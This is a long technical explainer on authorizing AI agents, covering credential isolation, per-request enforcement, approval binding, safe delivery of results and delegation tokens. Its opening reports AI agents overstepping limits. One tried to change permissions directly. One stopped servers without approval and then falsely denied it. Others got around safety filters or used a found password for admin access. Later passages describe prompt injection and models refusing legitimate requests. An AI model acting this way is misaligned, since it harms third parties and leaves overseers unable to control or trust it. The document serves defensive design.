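An agent may also exceed its authority because doing so would complete the task. Vivek Vuppala, who develops enterprise AI products, describes one case in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. His team was testing an assistant built to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant tried to change the permission directly instead of filing a request, although nobody had attacked it or told it to do so.

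An agent may give a false account of an action it took without approval. *The Agent Knew* (2026) describes a simulated company in which high-impact actions needed prior approval. An agent running the model Muse-Glimmer stopped a group of servers it had been told to leave running, and asked for permission only afterwards. When the request was refused, the agent reported that it had not stopped them.

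Anthropic found related behaviour while monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1. In rare cases the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. Together these cases made up less than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored.

A model may also use a credential that nobody gave it. SecurityWeek reports that during a security exercise Claude Opus 4.6 reached a third party's real system, which it believed was part of the test. The model found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access, without authorisation from the third party or under the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes two incidents partly to weak operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and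 willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

Agents can also exploit a system that does not check permissions. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw*, the security company Aikido gave an agent access to a fictional gym application whose server lacked an authorization check. The agent exploited this flaw in 9 of 10 tests. Aikido tested only one application, with the model's extended reasoning turned off, and expected more reasoning to lead to more refusals. But any caller could have exploited the flaw, so the lasting fix is for the server to check authorization for every request that names a record.

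### Keeping credentials from the model

Kasselman and colleagues keep credentials, including any needed to reach tools, from the model to stop it from using them directly or revealing them. In Ana's run, the model should produce only a proposed action, such as "read refunds in West". The harness, the software that carries out the model's tool calls, then adds the token and signs the request with a key that the model never receives.

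A harness that signs whatever the model proposes is itself a confused deputy, so it has to check each proposal before signing. Vuppala's design also limits the assistant's connection, which can check who has access to a dashboard but cannot change that access. A different service holds the credential for making changes, and it takes the approved account, dashboard and level of access from the workflow's record, never from the assistant.

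Hiding the agent's own credentials would not have stopped Opus 4.6 from finding somebody else's password. Companies also need to keep passwords out of files and systems that agents can read, and restrict which outside systems agents can reach. Tying tokens to a key with DPoP also helps.

### The checking procedure

The enforcement point should carry out six steps, in this order, for every request in the run:

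1. **Verify the token.** Check who issued it, whether its signature is valid, whether it is for this service and still current, and whether the caller holds the matching key.
2. **Match the principal, actor, task and run.** Compare the token with the dispatching software's record. Here they must be Ana, the finance agent, t-58 and r-4107, and the run must still be active.
3. **Freeze the full request.** Replace names and vague terms with exact values, such as a ledger's identifier and two dates, and store the result where the agent cannot change it.
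4. **Decide.** Compare the frozen request with the run's effective authority, including any restriction added since the run began.
5. **Execute that same request.** Send the stored copy and do not ask the model to write the request again.
6. **Refuse when unsure.** Treat a missing, outdated or contradictory answer at any step as a refusal.

In *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network and security company Cloudflare, Silverlock explains why the request must be frozen. DPoP does not cover the request's body or the arguments of tool calls, so the harness has to freeze these itself before it authorises the request. Otherwise an agent could pass the check with a request for March's refunds and then send one for the whole year.

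This gap exists in current products. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) audited ten frameworks for running agents. They could measure how firmly eight of these tied an approval to the action that followed. In four of the eight, the action could still change after a person had approved it.

The table shows how the procedure would handle five requests from the refund comparison, assuming that Ana and the agent service may both read South.

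| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read March refunds in West | Allow | The action and ledger are within the run's limits |
| Read South | Refuse | The task template does not include South |
| Approve a 200-euro refund, with the note "Ana approved this" | Refuse | The agent service may approve no refunds, and the note is not evidence |
| Read West with last Monday's token | Refuse | The token has expired and belongs to another run |
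| Read West while the grant record is unavailable | Refuse for now | The system cannot confirm that Ana's grant is still valid |

Before the agent sends West's rows to an outside charting service, the enforcement point must make another decision about whether to allow the transfer. Zhou and Zhang (2026) stress in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that permission to read a document does not include permission to transmit it. Approving the goal at the start also does not settle which services may receive the rows, because the agent may change how it pursues that goal once it sees the data.

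Vuppala describes a useful three-part test in Biometric Update, with the same signed-in user in each part. First, the tester follows the normal approval path and confirms that the user gets access. Next, the tester lets the agent attempt the change directly, which the application should refuse. Finally, the tester simulates a lost reply and repeats the request, which should leave only one request on file. For Ana's run, the second part could be an attempt to open South with a genuine token and a persuasive note.

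### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

The Agent Access Model puts these checks into a larger system. Its starting rule is "Do not trust the run", so permission for one action does not carry over to the next. Four controls outside the AI model check who the agent is, what task somebody authorised and which sensitive resources the run has already used.

| Control | What it does | In the refund comparison |
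|---|---|---|
| Agent Identity Broker | Issues a short-lived credential for one task | Issues a token for t-58 that expires no later than the run ends |
| Task-Scoped Access Engine | Sets the limits at dispatch and decides on each request | Allows reads in North, East and West |
| Mediation Layer | Checks tool calls in the harness and connections at the network | Refuses a call to South and blocks unapproved websites |
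| Trust Ratchet | Removes permissions after specified events and never restores them during the run | Closes outside connections before the model receives ledger data |

The harness can check whether a request reads a ledger or changes it, while the network can often check only the request's destination. If a fault in the harness lets a bad request through, the network may still block it. However, both rely on the same task policy, so an error in that policy affects both.

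The Trust Ratchet deals with requests that become dangerous only because of what came before them. Silverlock gives the example of a nightly agent that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers. At dispatch, the agent is allowed to open support cases with the processor. The report is sensitive, so the harness withholds it from the model until the system has closed the routes to the processor and its support desk. When a hidden instruction in a ledger later tells the agent to attach the account history to a support case, both the harness and the network block the request, although the original task allowed support cases.

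The agent can still post its summary to the finance team, but only as a status and totals in a fixed format with no free text, because a free-text field could contain the account history. The fixed format makes the agent less useful, and a broad ratchet rule will block some harmless work. Silverlock proposes using those refusals to improve the template for later runs, but never to widen the limits of a run in progress.

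Silverlock presents a reference architecture but does not measure how well it performs. It assumes that each run has one effective authority, fixed before dispatch, and that every tool call and connection passes through the controls. A company could start with one agent that uses an important system, replace the agent's permanent key with a task credential, and route all its requests through both checks.

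### Bu's verifier matrix

A company can have all these components and still assume that a check proves more than it does. For example, someone might take a valid agent identity as proof that Ana delegated her access. To prevent this, the draft *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols* (Bu, 2026) proposes a verifier matrix, a table with one row for each of 14 provisional classes of claim, numbered C-001 to C-014.

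A full row has 19 fields. The main ones record where the claim comes from, who verifies it and how, what it applies to, how recent it must be and what happens if verification fails. Another field, the accepted result, limits what other software may conclude from a successful check. A shortened matrix for Ana's run could look like this:

| Claim | Source | Check | If the check fails | What success leaves open |
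|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-001: the finance agent is acting | Token and proof of key | The ledger system verifies both | Refuse | Whether Ana delegated anything |
| C-002: Ana authorised the task | Her grant for t-58 | The authorization server confirms that she made it | Issue no token | Whether this request is within the grant |
| C-003: the run may read West | Limits in the token | The ledger system compares them with the frozen request | Refuse | Whether the agent needs West's data |
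| C-008: the authority is still current | Grant record and run status | The ledger system looks up both | Refuse until both are available | Whether it will still be current at the next request |
| C-005: the agent read West | The ledger system's own record | An auditor compares it with the run | Treat the action as unconfirmed | Whether anyone had authorised it |

Under Bu's rules, a verifier may also find a claim "indeterminate", for instance because a service it depends on did not respond. Software must not silently relabel that result as "allow". A combined result cannot be stronger than the results it depends on, so if Ana's grant is indeterminate, a valid signature from the agent does not make the combined result a success.

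The draft also makes it harder to overstate what a system has implemented. One successful exchange does not show that a check works, because the system must also reject a bad case. The company should therefore try a token from the wrong run before marking that row as implemented.

The matrix is for reviewing designs and does not enforce anything. It is one person's informational draft, not an IETF standard. The version dated 17 August 2026 expires on 18 February 2027, so its numbering may change.

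### When a human approval counts

Suppose Ben wants South in the comparison, and the agent shows a button in the chat asking Ana to allow it. A click does not by itself show who clicked or what that person agreed to. The agent may have written a misleading question, or something may have pressed the button on the agent's behalf. Kasselman and colleagues therefore require the confirmation to be bound to a grant from the authorization server before the agent uses it.

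Kodathala and colleagues set two conditions. Someone who controls the agent must not be able to produce the approval, and the approval must specify exactly the action that follows. They compare the second condition with European payment rules, under which a payment code applies to one amount and one recipient and becomes invalid if either changes. Their own design works as follows:

1. A gateway outside the agent's reach turns the proposed action into a standard description.
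2. The gateway's own code uses that description to write the text that the person sees. Any explanation from the agent appears separately and is marked as untrusted.
3. The person approves with a passkey, a cryptographic key held on their phone, which signs a fingerprint of the description.
4. The gateway executes the stored action once and rejects the approval if anyone tries to reuse it.

Ana's phone would show that she was approving the South ledger, along with the action and the run. The agent could not use her approval to read another ledger or to read South again next week.

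In tests, 15 language models acting as automated approvers caught 30% of attacks when they saw the agent's description of an action and 98% when they saw the gateway's. In one case, a user asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden recipient. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the agent's description, which left out that recipient, but refused it when they saw the gateway's. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

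No people took part, so these figures do not show how often Ana would notice a hidden recipient. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a human approver, and an agent that flooded the approver with requests still obtained approval 45% to 60% of the time. Using a second device had no measurable benefit over a trusted display on the agent's own computer, although the display protects less if an attacker controls that computer.

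Biometrics can give stronger evidence that the right person approved. In *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority*, Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar (2026) tie a face scan to the agent's identifier and the task's limits. On a standard set of face images, their best version recognised 96% of genuine matches and accepted no false ones. But in their design, the agent works out the limits that the person approves. A matching face would not show that Ana understood those limits, so she would still need a description of them from a source other than the agent.

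It is less clear whether an approval should be able to widen a run's limits. Zhou and Zhang define approval broadly enough to include expanding an existing grant, whereas Silverlock requires a new task for anything outside the original limits. A new task takes longer, but it is the better choice for South because the limits of r-4107 stay fixed and the dispatching software can check Ana's rights to the new ledger before any data reaches the model.

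Silverlock also recommends keeping approvals rare, because people who see many harmless prompts start approving them without reading. The system can allow ordinary reads within the task's limits, and refuse anything outside them, without asking Ana. It should ask her only about new templates and a few high-risk actions.

### Why better models still need the check

Models are getting better at respecting limits, which could make outside checks seem temporary. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists prompt injection much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is much less likely to make unauthorised transactions or take excessive access. Anthropic found a similar improvement in security exercises where models reached real systems. In some cases, an older model continued its attack despite evidence that it was on the open internet, while the latest model stopped when it recognised this.

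Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints, but somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it could not verify. Even a failure rate just under 0.01% would mean almost 100 failures in a million responses.

More basically, a model can act only on the information it has. The two executors in Cerruti and colleagues' study made no authorization errors when their memory was correct, but they almost always acted on false permissions. If Ana withdrew her grant a minute ago and the agent received no notice, even a model with perfect judgement would still treat West as readable. The ledger system can look up the current grant.

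A better model still helps because it will propose fewer forbidden actions and make better use of the access it has. The company can consider this when deciding which tasks to automate, while keeping the check on each request.

### What an outside check can know about purpose

An outside check is poor at judging why an agent acts. It can establish that a run is allowed to read West, but not whether the agent needs West's figures or is following a hidden instruction. It can also block work the user plainly wanted. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports 22 test runs in which outside checks raised false alarms. In 15 of them, the user had authorised a recipient only in free text, but the list of allowed recipients did not account for that text. In another, a rule required the agent to read a file before sharing it outside the company, although the user had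 already chosen the file.

Software can avoid many of these errors by turning the purpose into exact limits before the run. When Ana writes "send it to Ben", the software can find him in the company directory, ask her to choose if there are two Bens, and store u-20e8 as the recipient. The check can then compare the agent's chosen recipient with that ID. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between using information and obeying it. A trusted directory can help identify Ben, but a document that the agent reads cannot add another recipient.

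A second model could check whether each request serves the task. It might flag that the agent has read the same customer's refunds 40 times. It should only be able to stop a request or send it for review, because an attacker could mislead that model too. If it could also approve actions outside Ana's grant, the company would again be relying on a model to determine what she had authorised.

### What a correct check still misses

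The checking procedure enforces the limits it receives, including mistaken ones. Hardy notes that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became unsafe only when Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write in its own directory. If someone adds South to the task template by mistake, every later check will follow the template and allow the run to read South. People have to review the templates and grants as well as the refusals.

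A series of permitted requests can also do harm that no single request would. Reading one refund may be harmless, but reading every refund in three regions could reveal a customer's whole history. Surapani and colleagues identify how to limit such combinations as one of the main unsolved problems. A ratchet or a cap on the number of rows helps only if someone has foreseen the combination.

The checks do not catch every failure. An agent may find a connection that bypasses the gateway, or an attacker may control a destination that the company has approved. Ana may read an accurate description of a harmful action and still approve it.

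The result may be wrong even when every request is authorised. The agent could read all three ledgers with valid permission and then add East's refunds twice. Correctly checking those reads also does not determine which rows Ben may see.

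## Delivering the outcome to a beneficiary who may hold fewer rights

Run r-4107 ends with refund figures from North, East and West, and the enforcement point allowed every read. If the agent now sends Ben the whole comparison, he receives data from two ledgers that he may not open himself. Ana's rights allowed the reading. Delivery needs a separate decision, based on what Ben may see and on anything that an authorised person has agreed to release to him:

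Ben's version = finished report ∩ (what Ben may see ∪ what someone has approved for him)

Again, ∩ means "what both sets contain", and ∪ means "what either set contains". An approved release adds only particular figures for a particular recipient, so it does not let Ben open the East ledger or see East's figures next week.

Zhou and Zhang also treat delivery as a separate authorization, with conditions on content, recipient and approval, and they show how a system can lose those conditions. In their example, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system turns this permission into a general credential for sending mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly, but it would also deliver the summary if the agent sent it to Bob.

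The delivery token for Ana's run names Ben, so it limits where the report can go but not which figures it contains. If the company issues the token after Ben's version is approved, it can include a fingerprint of that version so the delivery service can refuse any other. The service should also check Ben's rights again just before sending, because cancelling his access later cannot recall a report he already has.

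### Withholding, releasing aggregates or asking someone

Suppose the ledgers contain these refunds for the week:

| Region | Refunds | Total in euros | Average in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40 | 12,000 | 300 |
| East | 1 | 4,200 | 4,200 |
| West | 25 | 10,000 | 400 |

The safest choice is to send Ben only the 40 rows for the North region. He gets them at once but has nothing to compare them with. The report should state that it leaves out two regions, or he may mistake North's total for the company's.

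Aggregates, such as averages and totals, would give him a comparison without showing him any rows from East or West. But East had only one refund, so its average of 4,200 euros is the amount of that refund. A filter that blocks ledger rows would let the figure through.

For example, the company could release an average only when it covers at least ten refunds. That rule would hide East's average and allow West's. It would still fail if the report also gave the total of 26,200 euros for all three regions. Ben can see North's 12,000, and he can work out West's 10,000 from its average and number of refunds. By subtracting both from the total, he would get East's 4,200.

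Combining East and West gives 26 refunds with an average of about 546 euros. This hides East's refund as long as the report doesn't also give West's figures separately. But that one refund makes up almost 30% of the combined total, so a reader who knows the usual size of West's refunds could guess that the total includes a large one. Some companies may want a second rule that limits how much a single refund can contribute to a total.

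Earlier reports matter too. If Ben learns on Monday that West's average for the month is 400 euros over 25 refunds, and on Tuesday that it is 410 over 26, he can calculate the new refund:

26 × 410 − 25 × 400 = 660 euros

The delivery check must therefore cover what Ben already has as well as the new report. Ordinary code should calculate the aggregates and apply these rules. The person responsible for the ledgers should approve the rules before the task runs.

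The third choice is to ask someone authorized to release East's figures. Ana might not be, since permission to read a ledger does not necessarily include permission to show it to a sales lead. The company has to decide who has that authority, and it cannot choose Ben. The request should show the exact figures and Ben's identity from the company directory, and an approval should cover only that version of the figures.

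Asking takes longest and needs someone's attention, so it suits exceptions better than a weekly report. For Ana's Monday comparison, the sensible default is North's rows plus any aggregates that pass the rules. If Ben needs more, he can ask, and the system can pass on his request.

### Why the model should not decide what to leave out

It would be easier to give the model the full comparison and tell it that Ben may see only North's rows. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models sort information in this way. It draws on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which whether information may be passed on depends on who it is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared.

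The study used 125 simulated office tasks. In each, an agent gathered material from tools such as email, chat and calendars, then wrote to a manager, a subordinate, a colleague, someone elsewhere in the organisation or an outsider. The material normally included four items the recipient needed and four the recipient should not get. A second model judged which items the final message disclosed.

The violation rate is the share of tasks in which the agent disclosed at least one sensitive item. Leakage is the share of all sensitive items that it disclosed, and conveyance is the share of needed items that it passed on. These are the results for three of the nine models:

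| Model | Violation rate | Leakage | Conveyance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 6.1% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 11.2% | 93.0% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 26.7% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest violation rate, but it also left out almost half of what recipients needed. Grok-3 had the highest violation rate. Models that conveyed more of the needed information also tended to leak more, although the correlation was moderate (0.40).

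Prompting helped GPT-5 a little. A general instruction to withhold sensitive information cut its violation rate from 27.8% to 21.3%, but conveyance fell to 81.0%. Asking it to reason about the sender, the recipient and each item gave a violation rate of 22.1% and conveyance of 84.9%. Ordinary user requests raised the violation rate, which nearly doubled when the user listed sources for the agent to consult without first removing anything sensitive.

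The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The tasks were synthetic, and the judge model's ratings matched people's 83% to 91% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. The tasks were also harder than Ben's case in one respect, because the agent had to work out from context what each recipient should see. The company already has an exact rule for Ben, and code can select North's rows every time, so there is little reason to use a model for this.

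Filters that search a finished message for secrets give weak protection. *AgentCIScope* (2026) tested 12 agents and found that they protected explicit identifiers and credentials far better than contextual or behavioural information. A sentence such as "East had one unusually large refund" contains no password or account number for a filter to catch. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Microsoft, also objects that such filters cannot detect whether an answer draws on data its reader is not allowed to see.

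### Shared channels, memories and caches

A group chat makes delivery harder because each message reaches everyone in it. If Ana asks about East in a channel that Ben reads, the agent's answer goes to both of them. Silverlock describes a less visible version of the problem, in which an agent summarises a source that only Alice is allowed to read, and then Bob asks a question. The agent may answer Bob from what it read for Alice, without looking up anything new.

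Giving each request its own credential does not prevent this. If Ben asks a follow-up question, his credential stops the agent from opening the East ledger, but the 4,200-euro refund may already be in the conversation that the model receives. The agent may also have saved the figure in a memory it uses for both Ana and Ben, or the software may have cached Ana's answer and returned it when Ben asked the same question. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* includes a case in which two users ran one application in separate sessions that shared a cache, which did not distinguish between them.

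*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tests how well assistants protect private information when they have to keep track of several readers. Models received private notes about an employee and answered on that person's behalf in simulated work chats. GPT-5.5 revealed private information in 14.2% of one-to-one replies and 26.7% of group replies, even though its instructions in both settings specified who should not receive it. Six of the seven models leaked more in groups.

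*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models with several users who had different rights. In one part, the model guarded a resource such as a salary database and had a list of people allowed to see it. Simulated users questioned the model over up to ten rounds, and some falsely claimed authorisation, applied pressure or played a role. One score out of 100 measured whether the model kept information from unauthorised users, and another measured whether it served authorised ones.

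GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but 60.4 for serving authorised users. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.1 and 84.1, and GLM-5.3 did well on both, with 98.1 and 92.9. A high privacy score can therefore come partly from refusing legitimate requests. In Ana's channel, a model that does this might keep East from Ben but also refuse to show it to Ana.

Privacy also tended to weaken as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. A company that tests its agent with one question from Ben will miss leaks that appear only in later rounds. Average scores can also make leaks look rarer than they are. In a closer analysis, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with a privacy score of 77.8, but it had disclosed something to an unauthorised user in 36.3% of conversations.

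Yang and colleagues then reran some conversations with only one person talking to the model. All four models they tried served authorised users better this way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also protected information better, but GPT-5.2, which had leaked nothing in the group, leaked in 32% of conversations when alone with an attacker. The protected data was in the model's context in both settings, so moving Ben to a private chat is not enough if East's figures are still in the context there.

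### Remedies for shared agents and what they cost

Tested remedies are still scarce. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* counted 118 cases of risk in 58 studies, and only 32 (27.1%) came with a response that someone had implemented or tested. Agent builders can use four approaches now, alone or in combination.

The agent keeps a separate context for each person, with its own conversation, memory and cache. Ben's context starts with North's rows and never receives East's, so the model cannot repeat East's rows to him. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports on experiments in which a shared memory returned one user's entries to another. Dividing the memory by user, filtering entries by owner, and checking the owner of each returned entry could each block the leak. Separate contexts lead to repeated work and a poorer group conversation,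 because the agent cannot use what Ana told it to help Ben.

Some separation designs still depend on a model's judgement. AirGapAgent, one of the systems that *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, uses one model to filter a user's data before a second model talks to outsiders. The second model can't reveal data it never received, but the first can make mistakes when filtering. Separate memories also have to handle deletion. *GateMem* (2026) tests whether shared memories stay useful while enforcing access limits and deleting what they should, and finds that current designs are still brittle.

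Bhatt and colleagues recommend giving the agent access only to what everyone involved may see, because this rule doesn't depend on predicting what a model will reveal. In their example, Alice uses an assistant to answer an email from Bob. Bob hides an instruction in his email, the assistant retrieves documents that only Alice may read, and the reply carries their contents back to him in coded wording. The attack can succeed even if a person reviews both messages. If the assistant can retrieve only what Alice and Bob may both read, it has nothing secret to put in the reply.

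The drawback is that Ana would lose the comparison whenever Ben was in the channel. The same trade-off applies to a model that a company has trained further on its own documents, since the model may repeat them. Bhatt and colleagues would let people use such a model only if they have permission to read every document in its training data, so adding documents can reduce the number of people who may use it. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning product includes a first version of this approach.

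Each item of data carries a label recording where it came from and who may see it. Silverlock suggests comparing these labels with the rights of the person asking, both before the data enters the model's context and before an answer leaves. A total that combines North and East would carry both labels, so Ben could receive it only if someone had approved its release.

Labels are easy to maintain when code adds two numbers but much harder when a model writes a paragraph, because any sentence the model writes after reading East's rows might depend on them. A cautious system would label all the model's later output "East" and might then withhold even a summary of North from Ben. CaMeL, one of the systems that Zhou and Zhang review, limits this problem by separating planning from data processing and tracking which values each result depends on. Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that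 preserves such labels from retrieval to delivery.

A **fixed output format** lets the model fill in only certain fields, and code checks them. In the reconciliation example from Silverlock's Agent Access Model, a trusted component stores the checked result and gives the model an identifier for it. The tool that posts to the finance channel accepts only this identifier, so the model cannot attach other text. Ben's format could contain North's rows and West's average, with no comment field.

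He would then get no explanation of why West's refunds had risen. A format can also allow too much information through. For example, a field for East's average would disclose the 4,200-euro refund even if the code strictly checked that the value was a number.

For this run, code can filter the rows and then build Ben's version from them in a fixed format. If he asks a follow-up question, the agent can start a separate context that contains only that version and North's ledger. Labelling every sentence would add a lot of work for little benefit. Labelling makes more sense for an agent that serves many people from many sources, where fixed formats would be too restrictive.

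### Payments, access rights and changed records

An outcome can also be money, a new right or a change to a record. The main danger then is that it goes to the wrong party. Suppose another task prepares refunds, and Ana approves them. A customer's email asks the company to pay 600 euros into "my new account". The email may be genuine, but it cannot determine who gets the money.

The payment software should find the beneficiary in a trusted directory, meaning one that the agent and the person asking cannot edit:

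1. It matches the customer to one stable identifier, and stops if it finds no match or more than one.
2. It takes the bank account from the customer's record, not from the email or the model's summary of it.
3. It shows Ana the customer, account and amount that it will use.
4. It checks the record again just before paying, and asks her again if the account has changed.

An attacker may try to change the directory first, so updating a bank account listed there needs its own approval. The company should confirm the change through contact details it already had. If one run could both update the account and pay into it, the directory would offer little protection.

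The beneficiary is not always the party named in the request.

| Outcome | Who may benefit | What to look up before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The holder of the receiving account | The payee's identifier and the account on record |
| Access right | The person or agent that gets the right, and anyone who can use that agent | The recipient's identifier and the list of people who can direct the agent |
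| Changed record | Anyone whose money, rights or results depend on the record | The record's subject and any calculations that use it |

It is easy to misjudge who benefits from an agent's access. If the company gives the finance agent access to a ninth ledger, the agent is the formal recipient, but everyone who can direct it may benefit, especially if it uses a shared account, as Claude Tag does in channels. The beneficiary of a changed record can be even harder to trace. If Ben's bonus depends on North's results, moving a refund from North to East benefits him even though the request doesn't name him.

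### Approvers who would benefit

Ana may approve refunds of up to 5,000 euros. If she requests a 300-euro refund for something she bought from the company herself, the amount is well within her limit, but another controller should decide. The software can enforce this by blocking the approval when the approver is also the beneficiary.

The comparison has to use more than one identifier. Ana is u-7c41 as an employee, but she may be customer c-881 in the sales system. Without the protected table that links a person's identifiers, the check would let the payment through.

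With Oracle's newer access product, a company can let people approve their own low-risk requests. This is reasonable for joining a mailing list, but the company should prohibit it for payments, ledger access and changes to financial records. When an agent requests such access for itself, neither the agent nor the person who would use the access through it should be able to approve the request.

Software cannot find every conflict of interest. Ana might approve a refund to a relative, or she and a colleague might regularly approve each other's claims. The company can require employees to declare their interests, and auditors can look for pairs who often approve benefits for each other. The check also has to happen before the outcome takes effect. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* describes tests in which agents bypassed required approvals and an invalid approval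 still led to a booking. The fault was harder to notice because the task looked successful.

The company behind an agent may be an undeclared beneficiary too. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) discusses Amazon's shopping agent, which can buy from other shops on a customer's behalf. Amazon does not tell customers how the agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives, or whether Amazon's profit or advertising relationships affect its recommendations. Genasci Smith and colleagues think disclosure alone would not be enough, because customers rarely see the options the agent rejected. They propose a legal duty of loyalty for the companies that develop and deploy such agents. Until such a duty exists, anyone approving an agent's purchases should find out whether its provider earns a commission on them.

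### When a beneficiary's wishes become instructions

An agent can also give a beneficiary too much influence. Suppose Ben writes in the thread, "Please leave out the three refunds from the trade fair, they weren't typical." Leaving them out would change the comparison Ana authorised and make Ben's region look better, even though the request sounds like a harmless preference from the person who will read the report.

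He can safely make some choices. The task template might let him pick the language, the format (table or chart), and the delivery time. If he reports that a clerk entered a refund twice, the agent can pass the report to Ana with the two entries. Leaving out refunds or adding a ledger changes the task, so Ana has to agree.

*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* found the same error in more adversarial settings. Other people could pressure an agent negotiating for its principal into making concessions or revealing the principal's limits. One tested mitigation told the agent which person was its principal and gave priority to the principal's briefing and stated positions.

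Yang and colleagues tested how models handle competing requests when the prompt states each user's level of authority. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 94.2% of tasks correctly when requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. Job titles could also mislead a model. In a version where someone with a junior title usually had the highest authority, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, although the three other models showed no clear change. A model might similarly give Ben's request extra weight because he is a sales lead.

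Removing the less authoritative requests before the model saw them did not reliably improve accuracy. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose by 15.3 points, but Qwen3-30B showed no improvement. Yang and colleagues point out that such a filter can also remove context the model needs, as it would if it deleted Ben's report of a duplicate refund.

The checks on ledger access would not catch the trade-fair request, because leaving out rows requires no extra permission. Code can catch it by comparing the finished report with the ledger. If North has 40 refunds and the report covers 37, the delivery service should hold the report until Ana has seen which three are missing and who asked for the change.

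## Keeping authority valid across sub-agents, schedules and repeated runs

So far the refund comparison has involved one agent on one Monday. But the finance agent may give part of the work to another agent, and the task may still be running months after Ana agreed to it. Each later step has to use her authority as it stands at that moment and stay within the limits she set.

### What stays fixed when an agent hands work on

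Suppose the finance agent asks another agent, the reader agent, to total West's refunds. Ana is still the principal, Ben is still the beneficiary, and the task and run keep their identifiers. The reader agent becomes the actor, and the finance agent is only the requester of this part of the work. The scope may shrink but not grow:

authority after the handover = authority before it ∩ reader agent's rights ∩ limits of the subtask

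Before the handover, the run may read North, East and West. If the reader agent may read North, South and West, and the subtask covers only West, the agent may read only West in this run. It may not use its own access to South, because the run never had that access. The agent's permission for this run should also expire no later than the run's original permission.

In several recent proposals, each handover keeps a record of the chain and narrows the scope. Surapani and colleagues caution that this pattern is a design intuition shared by a few early sources, not yet a consensus.

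### Nested actors in a token

Token exchange can record the handover by putting one `act` claim inside another. The finance agent sends the reader agent a token that has Ana as its subject. The reader agent exchanges it, together with its own actor token, for this one:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "u-7c41",
  "act": {
    "iss": "agent-platform",
    "sub": "a-51ce",
    "act": {
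      "iss": "agent-platform",
      "sub": "a-93bd"
    }
  },
  "aud": "ledger-system",
  "scope": "ledger.read",
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "ledger-task",
      "actions": ["read"],
      "ledgers": ["West"],
      "task": "t-58",
      "run": "r-4107"
    }
  ],
  "exp": 1796029800
}
```

The outer `act` identifies the current actor, the reader agent (a-51ce). The inner `act` identifies the previous actor, the finance agent (a-93bd). In a longer chain, the first actor would be the most deeply nested.

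Jones and colleagues require the ledger system to base its decision only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. The token lists earlier actors only for information, so the ledger system cannot apply the finance agent's limits to a request from the reader agent. Suppose Ana and the reader agent may both read a ledger that is not among the finance agent's 8. If the authorization server included that ledger in the token by mistake, the ledger system would allow the request, even though the finance agent could not pass on access it didn't have. The authorization server therefore has to narrow the scope before it issues the token.

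*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that token exchange does not define how to preserve and validate the path from one exchange to the next, and proposes six ways to do it.

### How a sub-agent loses the principal

The reader agent gets its instructions from the finance agent, so a developer can easily treat the finance agent as the source of authority. In that case, the reader agent exchanges the finance agent's own credential instead of the token that names Ana. The new token has the finance agent in `sub`, the reader agent in `act` and no mention of Ana.

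This may make no visible difference on the day of the run, because the reader agent opens West and returns the right total. But the ledger system has checked the request against the finance agent's 8 ledgers, not Ana's 12. If Ana loses access to West next week or cancels her grant, the reader agent can keep reading it. Surapani and colleagues call this the transitive delegation problem, in which a system can authenticate the final action but can no longer connect it to what the person authorised.

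McGuinness tries to prevent the mix-up by giving each claim one meaning, with the authorising principal in `sub` and the party using that authority in `act`. A company can also test for the mix-up by removing Ana's access to West in a test system, starting the comparison, and checking that the ledger system refuses the reader agent.

### Transaction tokens and the draft for agents

A request to the ledgers may pass through several internal services. If each one received Ana's access token, any of them could leak or misuse it. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) instead has the first service exchange the access token for a transaction token, which describes this one transaction and lasts a few minutes at most. Later services check the transaction token and pass it on unchanged. It is valid only within one trust domain, a group of systems under the same security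 policy, so an outside supplier hosting West should reject it.

A token service may replace a transaction token with a narrower one only if the original has not expired and the subject, transaction identifier and trust domain stay the same.

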